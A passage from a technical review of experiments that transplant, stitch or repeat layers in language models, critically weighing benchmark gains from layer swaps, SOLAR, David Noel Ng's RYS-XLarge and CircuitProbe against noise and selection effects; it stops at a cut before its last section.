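| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
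| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

In Swahili and Telugu, the default swap beat both parent models in all nine pairings. In Bengali and Japanese, the mathematics model did better on its own. Across the four languages, the default swap and the mathematics model both average about 32.7%. The best swap is a point higher, but choosing the best of several configurations inflates its score. The benefit is therefore limited to the two languages in which Llama 3.1 was weakest. Swapping three to five layers at the bottom and zero to two at the top worked about equally well. If these layers formed a discrete module, the results should have been sensitive to a shift of that size.

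Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, extended the method to four models and three languages. Swapped models averaged 21.5% on MGSM, compared with 20.4% for models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data and 19.0% before any fine-tuning. Bandarkar and Peng also tested whether mathematics training takes effect in the middle layers. On English problems, training every layer raised the average score from 78.4% to 80.1%. Training still raised it to 79.8% with the first eight and last four layers frozen, but freezing the middle layers instead gave 78.2%, which is no gain. This is half of a double dissociation, though the differences are all less than two points.

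Bandarkar and colleagues warned that their fine-tuning was short and their models had barely diverged, which might explain why the layers fitted together so well. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, trained for much longer, on about 10 billion tokens per language. They turned the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base into six specialists, each of which writes out its reasoning in one language. The English specialist reasoned best, so they copied its layers 13 to 22 into the other five (13 to 20 for Chinese). The table shows average accuracy on tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, in the language of each row. The last column shows, for comparison, the accuracy of a model they trained on questions and answers in that language but with the reasoning in English.

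| Language | Specialist | English specialist | Specialist after swap | Trained to reason in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 66.5 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 38.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

The Swahili row is the most informative because the English specialist answers Swahili questions poorly, yet ten of its layers improve a model that answers them well. The swapped models also kept reasoning in their own language. Lasbordes and colleagues had chosen the block on the French tests, so the gains in German, Spanish and Swahili are partly independent of that choice, although the tests are translations of the same questions. When they took the block from the German or Chinese specialist instead, the French model did not improve. The gain therefore depends on what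 the block learned, not just on disturbing the model or inserting a block of the right length and depth. Of all the transplants, this one comes closest to what we would expect if the models had discrete modules.

The late border of the block is less clear. Blocks that extended past layer 22 made the French model stop reasoning in French. The block that worked for French made about 60% of Chinese answers drift into English partway through, and ending it at layer 20 fixed this. Westerhoff and colleagues placed the late border in Qwen3-8B, a model from the same family, at about layer 25. All three figures fall in the same part of the stack, but the border moves with the language and the measurement, so it looks more like a gradual transition than the edge of a distinct part.

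Swapping layers between a base model and its fine-tuned version has given mixed results. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) combines the lower layers of an aligned model (one fine-tuned to behave as its developers want) with the upper layers of its base model. The number of layers from each parent sets the balance between varied and high-quality output, so the effect is predictable, but it is a gradual adjustment rather than the exchange of a part. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that some hybrids fell outside the range of their two parents, which is not the predictable effect that moving a module should have. On a test involving the authorship of texts, eight lower layers from a fine-tuned model abolished a distinction that the base model made, even though the 24 layers above them came from the base model.

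### Transplants that need further training

Developers also use copied layers to build larger models, but they train the result afterwards. For *SOLAR 10.7B*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) started from the weights of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. They made a copy, removed the last eight layers from the original and the first eight from the copy, and joined what was left. The resulting 48-layer model runs layers 1–24 and then layers 9–32 (numbered from 1), which is the same path as repeating block 9–24 once. However, the two copies of that block can change independently in training.

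Before any further training, the enlarged model scored below Mistral 7B. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the point where layer 24 feeds into layer 9. They think stacking two complete copies would have been worse, because layer 32 would have fed into layer 1, the largest jump possible. Performance recovered quickly with continued pretraining, and the finished model, SOLAR, averaged 66.04 on six benchmarks, against 60.97 for Mistral 7B. However, SOLAR had also been trained on more text, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the added layers. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) compares several ways of adding layers and includes the necessary control, a model that gets the continued pretraining without the extra layers. One of the methods it tests, LLaMA Pro, avoids the initial drop by setting the output of each copied layer to zero, so that the enlarged model starts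 out computing exactly what the original did.

Later work also transplants layers first and trains the model afterward. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers transplanted the compatible weights of an earlier model and then trained on about 12 trillion tokens. After that much training, the transplant is a head start and provides little evidence about modularity. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) describes a method that takes a block of middle layers from a donor model, trains it separately, inserts it into a recipient and fine-tunes the result. The blocks worked best near the start of the recipient, even though they came from the middle of the donor. This would be odd if a block's function belonged at a particular depth, but the final fine-tuning may have given the block a new function.

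### Donors with and without a common ancestor

In Goliath and the layer swaps, the donor and recipient descend from the same pretrained model. They therefore inherit the same directions for storing information, and fine-tuning may hardly change those directions. Separately trained models need not share them. *Represented but misread* uses CKA, a similarity measure that equals 1 for a perfect match, to compare the hidden states that base and fine-tuned versions of three models produce for the same texts. The scores were between 0.97 and 0.999, but fell as low as 0.44 at the position where the model forms its answer.

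Swapping a layer between two fine-tunes of the same model moves only the changes that fine-tuning made, because the original model's weights are the same in both. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) explicitly works with these changes, choosing or blending two sets of them for each layer, or separately for its attention and feed-forward parts. A successful swap may therefore show only that two sets of changes to one model are compatible. Lasbordes and colleagues also moved a block in which the changes for different languages were unusually similar. The average cosine similarity between these changes was about 0.6 there and low at both ends of the stack.

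Common ancestry explains why the block fits, but not why only the English block helped, since the German and Chinese specialists had the same ancestor. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the evidence that different depths learn different things, but it does weaken the idea that a block can be moved into any model of the right width. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* notes that stacking layers, unlike averaging weights, doesn't require a common parent, but this means only that the stacked model will run, not that it will perform well.

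Researchers who join separately trained models usually train a small map to convert the hidden state at the seam, while both models stay frozen. This is model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced for image networks in 2015. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) recommends a map with very little capacity, so that it can align the two models but can't do their work for them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a map of the form

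h_B ≈ h_A P + b

where the matrix P and the vector b are the only things that training changes. They joined models of different sizes within a family, which share training data but can't share weights. The table gives the loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small below large | Large below small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
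| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

A linear map is enough to produce a working model, so the two sizes must represent much of the same information in a similar form. But no hybrid performed better than the weaker of the two models it combined. The upper layers of GPT-2 medium added nothing to what GPT-2 small could already do, and those of Gemma 2 9B made predictions much worse.

Even a successful stitch can be hard to interpret. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small image networks in *Model Stitching* and found that accuracy could be high even when the sending layer came from much deeper in its network than the receiving layer did. They suspect that the trained map produces a different input that happens to work, rather than the one the receiving layer expects. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) avoids this problem by aligning GPT-2 medium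 with a smaller GPT-2 through their token embeddings, without training the connection. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, three of 11 attempts reached about 70%, and the rest were not clearly better than chance.

The most dissimilar pair is in *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), which joined Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, to RWKV-4, a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. Both had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The pair was chosen to make joining easier, since both models have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, use the same tokens and were pretrained on the same text. Even so, the average CKA between same-numbered layers was only 0.05. CKA ignores rotations, so the models' hidden states differ by more than a rotation.

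Kotama and colleagues trained one adapter to convert hidden states between Pythia and RWKV, in either direction and at any layer. The adapter had 1.9% as many parameters as the two models together. The resulting hybrids, which combined layers from both models, could answer multiple-choice questions, and those whose writing the researchers examined produced grammatical text. A hybrid with the first five layers of Pythia and the last 27 of RWKV was about as accurate as RWKV alone. But no hybrid matched Pythia, and prediction became much worse on Wikipedia articles, which were unlike the adapter's training text.

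The adapter accounts for part of this shortfall. It recovered only about 70% of the variance in a model's hidden states when it encoded them and converted them back for the same model, and 56 to 59% when it converted them for a different model. A better adapter might produce better hybrids, but the models would still need a trained component to exchange hidden states.

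## Running a block of middle layers twice

Running a block twice inside its own model avoids the main difficulty of a transplant, because all the weights involved were trained together. In mid-2024, prompted by Goliath-120b, the self-described AI hobbyist David Noel Ng looked for a place where jumping back to an earlier layer would improve a model. He described the work in a March 2026 blog post, *LLM Neuroanatomy*.

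His other clue was that language models can read a question written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and reply in the same code. He thought it implausible that a model would have a complete second set of reasoning machinery just for Base64. He inferred that the early layers translate the code into a form the rest of the model already uses, and the late layers translate the answer back. The middle layers would then work on the same form whatever the language of the question.

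Ng also discussed the work on Hacker News, in a thread he started under his user name, dnhkng (2026), *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*. The commenter gwern objected that training data scraped from billions of web pages almost certainly contain conversations in Base64. Ng accepted this but thought his argument still held, because he infers that the model translates its input into a shared form, however it learned to do so.

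### Scanning every block

Ng describes each version of a model by a pair of numbers (i, j), with the layers numbered from 0. The model runs normally through layer j−1, jumps back to layer i and continues to the end, so that layers i to j−1 run twice. In a model with N layers, the path is

0, 1, …, j−1, i, i+1, …, N−1

Since i can be any layer and j can be anything from i+1 to N, there are N(N+1)/2 such versions. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B has 80 layers, so it has 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 versions.

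Testing every version on two gaming graphics cards was feasible only with very short tests. The first of Ng's two probe tasks has 16 arithmetic questions, most of them about cube roots. Models tend to get such questions almost right, but leave off the last digit, swap two digits in the middle, or add a stray character that the marking program can't read. All-or-nothing marking would discard this information, and with 16 questions the score could only move in steps of 6.25 percentage points. Ng's program therefore gives partial credit for a partly correct number. The drawback is that a version that merely stops dropping the last digit will score higher without being any better at finding roots.

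The second probe has 16 scenarios from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The model reads about a social situation and rates how strongly a character feels each of several emotions. Its score depends on how close its ratings are to reference ratings. Arithmetic and emotion have little in common, so if repeating a block improves both scores, the improvement is less likely to come from a quirk of one test.

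Ng plots the results as a heat map with one square for each pair (i, j), red where the score rose and blue where it fell. For Qwen2-72B he chose (45, 52), which means layers 45 to 51 run twice. This makes 87 layer runs instead of 80, or 8.75% more.

### The leaderboard scores

Ng applied this repeat to calme-2.1-qwen2-72b, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and called the result RYS-XLarge (for "Repeat Your Self"). It took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable models. The table compares scores before and after the repeat. The scores before it come from MaziyarPanahi's model card, *calme-2.1-qwen2-72b*, and those after it come from *Adding Evaluation Results*, where the automated account leaderboard-pr-bot recorded them.

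| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.0% |
| BBH | 23 varied, difficult tasks | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.5% |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.6% |
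| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.3% |
| Average | | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.6% |

The percentages Ng published are relative changes, like those in the last column. The 17.7% gain on MuSR is a rise of 3.57 points, and the average rose by 1.14 points. The score on IFEval fell, although Ng claims in a summary on Hacker News that every benchmark improved. Hugging Face describes IFEval as a test of whether a model obeys instructions such as including a keyword or using a certain format.

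Almost all of the average gain comes from MATH and MuSR. The leaderboard rescales most scores so that random guessing counts as zero, which makes small differences look larger. On GPQA, the gain of 0.45 points is about four more correct answers out of nearly 1,200. On MuSR, the gain of 3.57 points is about 2.6 points of ordinary accuracy, judging from the raw and rescaled scores of related models, or about 20 of the 756 questions. The standard error of a single accuracy score on a test of that size is about 1.8 points.

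These scores also vary between fine-tunes of Qwen2-72B in which no layer runs twice. MaziyarPanahi produced calme-2.2-qwen2-72b by the same process as calme-2.1, but with some different settings and longer training. It scored 41.16 on MATH, well above RYS-XLarge, but only 16.52 on MuSR. A change in fine-tuning can therefore produce individual gains as large as those of RYS-XLarge, and a similar drop on IFEval, where calme-2.2 scored 80.08.

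The averages vary less. Calme-2.2 averaged 43.40, and another fine-tune, Qwen2-72B-Orpo, averaged 43.77 in Hugging Face's copy of the leaderboard table. These two and calme-2.1, none of which repeats layers, are within 0.4 points of one another, and RYS-XLarge is a full point above the best of them. Three models are a small sample, but the comparison suggests a small real improvement. It can't show that layers 45 to 51 are special, because Ng didn't submit versions that repeat a different block of seven middle layers.

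Later models scored much higher on the leaderboard after further training. dfurman (2024), in *CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1*, presents a fine-tuned descendant of RYS-XLarge as the top model of October 2024, with an average of 51.24. Ng says that the top four models as of 2026 are still descendants of his, though some may be only loosely related. A third-party listing, PromptLayer's *calme-3.2-instruct-78b*, gives the base of one high-scoring model as Qwen2.5-72B, a later release. If that is correct, the model could have inherited the arrangement of layers but not the weights. None of these scores isolates the effect of repeating layers, because that would require a comparison with a model that had the usual 80 layers and the same fine-tuning.

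### Four searches on Qwen3.5-27B

In a second post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng asks whether the result was a fluke of Qwen2-72B. He chose Qwen3.5-27B, a newer 64-layer model, which he considered a harder case because he had noticed that smaller models separate their stages less cleanly. He searched in four ways, scoring every version on the two 16-item probes.

The first search was again a scan of single blocks, of which a 64-layer model has 2,080. In the second, Ng took one layer at a time and ran it two to eight times in a row, which makes 448 versions.

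In the third search, Ng combined several blocks. He used a beam search, which keeps a short list of the best versions so far, tries adding one more block to each, and cuts the list back to the best. He kept 24 versions at each step and allowed up to 56 extra layer runs. He had tested 3,024 versions when his 14-hour budget ran out.

For the fourth search, Ng built a surrogate model, a statistical predictor that quickly estimates a version's scores from the list of layers it repeats. He trained it on 4,411 versions he had already measured. On 232 others, the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.93 for the sum of the two scores, 0.94 for emotion and 0.79 for arithmetic, where 1 would mean an identical order. He then used the surrogate to rank two million new versions, filtered out the oversized and implausible ones, and measured the top 100. These correlations may overstate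 how well the surrogate handles unfamiliar combinations, because the 232 test versions came from the same searches as the training versions and probably resembled them.

The table shows the best result of each search. Gains are changes from the unaltered model on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Search | Layers repeated | Extra layer runs | Arithmetic | Emotion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single block | 24–34 | 11 | +0.1203 | +0.0900 | +0.2104 |
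| Single layer | 10, run three times | 2 | +0.0774 | +0.0071 | +0.0845 |
| Several blocks, up to 20% extra | 28–33 and 43–44 | 8 | +0.0978 | +0.1232 | +0.2210 |
| Several blocks, any size | 9–19, 24–34, 39–44 and 43–45 | 31 | +0.1122 | +0.1275 | +0.2397 |
| Surrogate's top choice | 19, 43 and 51 | 3 | +0.0328 | +0.0824 | +0.1152 |

Combining blocks helped little. The version with four blocks uses 23 more layer runs than the version with two but gains only 0.0187 more. Ng told a reader in a Hacker News thread that running the same block additional times did not help either (realberkeaslan, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*).

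Scores on the arithmetic probe were also close to the maximum. Ng gives the unaltered model's score as 0.8763 in the single-layer search, which used the same 16 questions, and the best block raises it to 0.9966. The leading versions make almost no mistakes, so the probe can't be used to determine which of them is best.

Ng considered 16 questions too few for final claims, so he wrote 120 arithmetic questions and assembled 139 EQ-Bench scenarios. The arithmetic questions comprised 60 square roots, 30 cube roots and 30 multiplications. He retested 397 versions on these larger sets, about 100 from each search. He then looked for versions that no other version beat on both size and score, and found four.

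| Layers run twice | Ng's notation | Extra layer runs | Arithmetic | Emotion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | (33, 34) | 1 | +0.0179 | +0.0945 | +0.1124 |
| 31–33 | (31, 34) | 3 | +0.0207 | +0.0972 | +0.1179 |
| 30–34 | (30, 35) | 5 | +0.0279 | +0.0979 | +0.1257 |
| 26–33 | (26, 34) | 8 | +0.0279 | +0.1009 | +0.1288 |

Ng stresses that all four are single contiguous blocks and that none of the elaborate combinations remained. But the first block contains only layer 33, and repeating it gives 87% of the best total gain with an eighth of the extra computation.

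The gains were also smaller on the larger sets. The highest-scoring version always survives, whatever its size, so no version gained more than 0.1288 in total on these sets. The winner of the beam search had gained 0.2397 on the small sets, so it lost at least 46% of that gain. The block from 24 to 34, which had gained 0.2104, lost at least 39%. Most of the loss was in arithmetic, where the four survivors gained at most 0.0279, equivalent to three to four extra correct answers out of 120. The different mix of questions may explain part of the drop. The gains on emotion shrank much less.

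### The luck of the best version

A gain that shrinks on new questions is what one expects when a search has picked the luckiest of many versions. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that repeating a block never changes the model's true ability. Each version will still answer some of the 16 questions differently from the original, so the measured gains will scatter around zero. If the 3,240 gains are independent and follow a normal distribution, the probability that all of them stay below z standard deviations is

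Φ(z)^3240

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. This probability is one half when z is about 3.5. The best version of a model that no repeat can improve will therefore typically be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Turning this into a score requires knowing how much a repeat changes the mark on a typical question. If that change had a standard deviation of 0.2, which is plausible, the average over 16 questions would have a standard deviation of 0.2/√16 = 0.05. The luckiest of 3,240 useless repeats would then appear to gain about 0.18, more than any gain in arithmetic that Ng found in Qwen3.5-27B.

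This estimate is too high, because the versions' errors are correlated. If the 3,240 versions carried only as much independent variation as 300, the best would lie about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and with 30, about 2.0. Many versions also damage the model, especially those that repeat layers near the ends of the stack, so they have no chance of scoring highest by luck. The estimate falls proportionally less than the effective number of versions, however, because the expected maximum depends only weakly on that number.

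The same overlap makes a red area in a heat map weaker evidence of structure in the model. A good block is usually surrounded by other good blocks, but noise alone can produce this pattern. Neighbouring versions share much of their computation, so if one scores well by chance, its neighbours probably will too.

Ng responds to the charge of luck by pointing out that he chose the block using one set of questions and tested the model on another, the leaderboard benchmarks. The search therefore can't have inflated the scores of RYS-XLarge. The only uncertainty in the 1.14-point gain comes from the ordinary uncertainty of the benchmarks and the variation between fine-tunes.

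The reply is weaker for Qwen3.5-27B, because Ng used the larger question sets to pick the final four versions out of 397, though not in the four searches. If none of the 397 versions had a real effect and their results were independent, the best would score about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. Scores on larger sets are less noisy, so if the standard deviation for one question is again 0.2, the luckiest version would seem to gain about 0.05 on either set. The emotion gains are about twice that and the arithmetic gains about half, so on these assumptions selection alone could account for the arithmetic results but not the emotion results.

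The gains on emotion have a different weakness. All four versions gained between 0.0945 and 0.1009, although the longest block has eight times as many layers as the shortest. Ng calculated each gain by subtracting the unaltered model's score. If that score were too low for some incidental reason, such as the marking program rejecting the format of the model's answers, every version would appear to gain about the same amount.

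The result for layer 33 is some reason to suspect this, or at least to distrust the small probe. In the single-layer search, repeating a layer never raised the score on the 16 scenarios by more than 0.0131. That search included running layer 33 twice, which raised the score on the 139 scenarios by 0.0945. Running the same 139 scenarios on a set of versions that nobody expects to help would show whether the gain is specific to layers around 33.

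### Ng's argument for circuits

Ng concludes that training divides the layer stack into circuits, by which he means blocks of several layers that each perform one complete operation and work only as a whole. In interpretability research, a circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a behaviour. Ng compares his circuits to a seven-step recipe, where repeating one step achieves little.

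In his summary on Hacker News, dnhkng bases this on which block lengths help. He says that repeating a single layer or too few layers does nothing, repeating too many does harm, and only blocks of about seven layers work. If this held in general, it would be good evidence for modules in the strict sense, because the effect of a repeat would depend on the block starting and ending at the right layers.

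The results on Qwen3.5-27B contradict the first part. Running layer 10 three times raised the arithmetic score by 0.0774 on the small probe, and running layer 33 twice gives most of the gain on the large sets. *One Layer, +12%*, an independent scan of a small model by Austin's Nerdy Things, also reports its headline gain from a single layer. The surrogate's top choice fits the recipe analogy even less, since it repeats three isolated layers (19, 43 and 51) rather than a block. Ng sees a core unit in Qwen3.5-27B at around layers 30 to 34, but repeating layer 33 alone achieved almost as much as repeating all five, which should not happen if they formed an operation that works only when complete.

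It's possible that Qwen2-72B has indivisible blocks and Qwen3.5-27B doesn't. But Ng presents the circuits as a general property of transformers, and says he also found them in Llama-3-70B and Phi-3. He published a rearranged version of Phi-3, and his model card, *RYS-Phi-3-medium-4k-instruct*, lists its leaderboard average as 28.38. The card doesn't give the original model's score, so this doesn't show an improvement.

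The existence of a best block length is also weaker evidence for a circuit than it appears, because a best length can arise without one. Repeating a longer block adds more computation, but it also returns the hidden state to layer i from further down the stack, where it is less like the input that layer normally receives. If the extra computation helps and the mismatch hurts, some intermediate length will score best even in a stack with no internal borders.

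SOLAR 10.7B performed poorly before further training. Ng attributes this to copying layers that process the input, because he thinks a model should have only one set of them. But SOLAR repeats only middle layers, so a likelier cause is the one Kim and colleagues give, the long jump from the end of the repeated block back to its start.

The edges of the supposed circuit are not clearly sharp either. The four surviving versions of Qwen3.5-27B start at layers 26, 30, 31 and 33 and have almost the same gains on emotion, so the start can move by seven layers with little effect. The end varies less, with three blocks stopping after layer 33 and the other after layer 34. This could mark a border, but it could also mean that repeating layer 33 produces most of the gain, since it is the only layer all four blocks share. These four versions also survived a selection, so their results don't show how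 badly neighbouring blocks did.

Ng's last argument is that the maps differ between tasks. On Qwen3.5-27B, arithmetic scores rose across a broad range of middle blocks, while the region that helped with emotion was narrower and more clearly bounded. This falls short of a double dissociation, because the best blocks for the two tasks overlap and each improves both scores. Repeating layers 24 to 34 gave the largest gain in arithmetic and also raised the emotion score by 0.0900. Repeating layers 29 to 33, the best block for emotion, raised the arithmetic score by 0.0644.

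Single layers come closer to a double dissociation. Running layer 10 three times improved the arithmetic score and left the emotion score almost unchanged. Running layer 27 twice lowered the arithmetic score by 0.0405 and raised the emotion score by 0.0131. But a gain of 0.0131 on 16 scenarios is tiny, and Ng picked both layers because they had the most favourable scores out of 448 versions. A convincing test would require choosing the two layers using one set of questions and measuring the dissociation on another.

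Ng also cites the similarity of hidden states as evidence, from a smaller comparison than the one with 64 sentences. Evan Maunder, a reader of his first post, had passed the same sentence through a model in English, Mandarin and Base64, and found that the three hidden states converged in the first few layers and separated again in the last. Ng extended this by comparing a sentence about photosynthesis and a line of verse, each in English and Chinese. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the cosine similarity was 0.920 for the same content in different languages and 0.882 for different content in the same language. After centring the vectors, he placed the encoding stage in layers 0 to 5, the middle stage (which he calls reasoning) from about layer 10 to layer 50, and the decoding stage from about layer 55.

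With so few texts, the centring creates part of the pattern. In the middle layers, texts with different content in the same language had negative similarity, which Ng takes as a sign that the model actively separates content from language. But four centred vectors always sum to zero. If they have equal lengths, the six cosines between them must sum to −2, so when the two same-content pairs have positive cosines, the other four must be negative on average. Only the positive cosines are therefore informative about the model.

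The layers that Ng found useful to repeat lie mostly within his reasoning stage. He explains that if a middle layer's input and output have the same general form, the model can loop back without giving a layer a hidden state it can't process. This reasonably explains why repeating middle layers does little harm, but not why it should help. It also supports a weaker claim than the one about circuits. A stage of about 40 layers with a common form is a functional region, but the similarity measurements don't distinguish a block of five or seven layers inside it.

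The range of layers that can be repeated without harm may depend on which parts of each layer are repeated. In a later post, Ng writes that duplicating early or late layers breaks the model. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found that duplicating the initial layers once or twice often improved performance substantially on a range of language tasks, with or without fine-tuning. Both findings can be true, because they duplicated only the attention part of a layer, while Ng repeats the feed-forward part as well. In that case, the damage Ng sees from repeating early layers would come from repeating the feed-forward part, or from repeating both parts together.

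## Searching for the blocks worth repeating

If a model contains blocks that do distinct jobs, people who search it with different questions should find the same blocks. Several researchers have looked for blocks worth repeating in models that Ng did not scan, and their candidates range from the first layer to the last three layers.

### The cost of a sweep

A sweep that repeats every block in turn, as Ng's did, takes a lot of computing time. Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, considers only blocks of three to five layers, of which an N-layer model has

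(N − 2) + (N − 3) + (N − 4) = 3(N − 3)

A 40-layer model therefore has 111 candidates, compared with 820 contiguous blocks of any length. For each candidate, the researcher has to write a modified model file, load it and run the test questions. Panuganti puts the total at 15 to 30 hours on a graphics processor.

Testing fewer blocks or asking fewer questions saves time but limits what the search can establish. A search restricted to blocks of three to five layers could not have found Ng's seven-layer block in Qwen2-72B, or layer 33, which did so well on its own in Qwen3.5-27B. A search that moves the block five layers at a time can't show whether the block has sharp boundaries.

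### How CircuitProbe ranks blocks

CircuitProbe is a program that predicts which blocks are worth repeating without asking the model any questions. It runs 10 to 50 short texts through the unaltered model and records five statistics for each layer i:

- the size of the layer's change to the hidden state, |h_i − h_(i−1)|
- the cosine between h_i and h_(i−1)
- the growth in length, |h_i| / |h_(i−1)|
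- how much the layer's output varies from text to text
- roughly how many different directions the layer's changes take

The program then gives every candidate block two scores. Most of their terms are z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a block lies from the model's average. The first score is

S_stability = 1.5 z_gradient + z_growth + t_transition + 0.5 z_rank

The gradient term is high when neighbouring layers in the block change the hidden state by similar amounts. The growth term favours blocks where the variance grows at a rate typical of the model, and the rank term favours blocks that change the hidden state in many directions. The transition term is a bonus for blocks just after layers with much larger changes. Panuganti suggests that at this point the hidden state settles into a form suitable for reasoning, and that a second pass refines it.

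The second score is

S_anomaly = z_change + z_sim + z_var + z_rank

One of CircuitProbe's two scores is high for blocks that change the hidden state a great deal, turn it away from its previous direction and respond differently to different texts. CircuitProbe rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and ranks each block by the higher of the two. This takes about five minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with 14 billion parameters.

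The ranking uses no answer key, so a lucky benchmark score can't influence it. But neither formula measures whether repeating the block helps.

Panuganti ran CircuitProbe on nine models. In all of them, the block with the highest stability score starts between 9% and 25% of the way through the stack, and the block with the highest anomaly score lies between 86% and 100%. Panuganti concludes that all nine models have two kinds of reasoning circuit, using "circuit" as Ng does, to mean a block of layers. However, the formulas would produce much the same pattern without any circuits, because every ranking has a top entry, the transition bonus favours blocks just after the turbulent first layers, and the largest changes to the hidden state often come at the end. The starting positions also stayed the same when Panuganti translated the texts into Hindi, Chinese and French, which makes the statistics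 reliable but isn't evidence that these layers reason.

A better test is whether CircuitProbe finds a block that a sweep has already identified. For Phi-4, a 40-layer Microsoft model, Panuganti used the result of another project, LLM Circuit Finder, which had tested 42 versions of the model and selected layers 6 to 10. CircuitProbe's stability score ranked this block 6th of 114, and a random ranking would place it that high about 5% of the time. But Phi-4 also helped to shape the method. The anomaly score alone had ranked the block 93rd, and Panuganti developed the combined score after studying the statistics of blocks already thought to be useful.

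### A probe with 17 questions

Panuganti also repeated blocks in two other models. In Mistral-7B, repeating layers 2 to 4 raised the score on a small reasoning probe from 29.4% to 70.6%, the largest gain of the 12 versions tested. The probe almost certainly has 17 questions, which would mean the score rose from 5 correct answers to 12. No shorter test can give both percentages, and the other reasoning results that Panuganti reports also match multiples of one seventeenth.

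The gain of 41.2 percentage points is therefore seven more correct answers. If repeating a block made no difference, and every version had a true accuracy of 40% with independent errors, at least one of the 12 versions would still get 12 or more questions right about 12% of the time. The best-scoring block is only one layer away from CircuitProbe's prediction of layers 3 to 5, which makes luck somewhat less plausible.

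On a larger test that Panuganti put together, however, repeating the block lowered Mistral-7B's score from 52.8% to 47.2%, or 14 fewer correct answers. The test has 250 questions, with 100 on school mathematics and 50 each on causes, logical deduction and dates. Panuganti suggests that the repeat strengthens particular reasoning abilities but disrupts broader skills such as following instructions and formatting. But this test also consists of reasoning tasks, so a general improvement in reasoning should have shown up unless formatting errors hid it.

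The probe's small size also weakens the other results. Repeating the "known" block in Phi-4 improved reasoning by 5.88 points, which is one more correct answer, although it also raised a mathematics score by 7.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, repeating layers 3 to 5 left the reasoning score at 100%, while repeating layers 8 to 10 lowered it to 94.1%. Panuganti cites this as evidence that blocks have precise borders, but the difference is again one question. The result also doesn't confirm CircuitProbe's published prediction for this model, layers 6 to 10, which includes the block that did worse and doesn't overlap with the one that did better.

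Panuganti says that moving a block by one layer eliminates the benefit, yet also counts a prediction that is two layers off as a success. If the first claim is right, that prediction is no use. The best evidence for a sharp border is in Mistral-7B, where extending the repeated block from layers 2–4 to layers 2–6 reduced the number of correct answers from 12 to 4 out of 17. That is a large drop even for so few questions, but it is a single comparison.

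### Gains in small models and losses in larger ones

Panuganti ran the 250-question test on six models and concluded that repeating a block helps models with up to 3 billion parameters and harms those with 7 billion or more.

| Model | Before | After | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
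| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

With 250 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 50% is about 4.5 points if the errors are independent, and less if both versions tend to fail on the same questions. Only TinyLlama improved by clearly more than that. Its starting score is about what a model would get by guessing on the three multiple-choice tasks and getting every mathematics question wrong, so the repeat may have made it give recognisable answers more often.

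The scores before the repeat are also strange, because Qwen2.5-1.5B beats versions of the same model with two and five times as many parameters. This ordering suggests that the scores depend partly on how each model writes its answers, since the marking program looked for the expected answer in the model's text. Ng's leaderboard result for a 72-billion-parameter model is another reason to doubt that size alone determines whether a repeat helps.

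### LLM Circuit Finder

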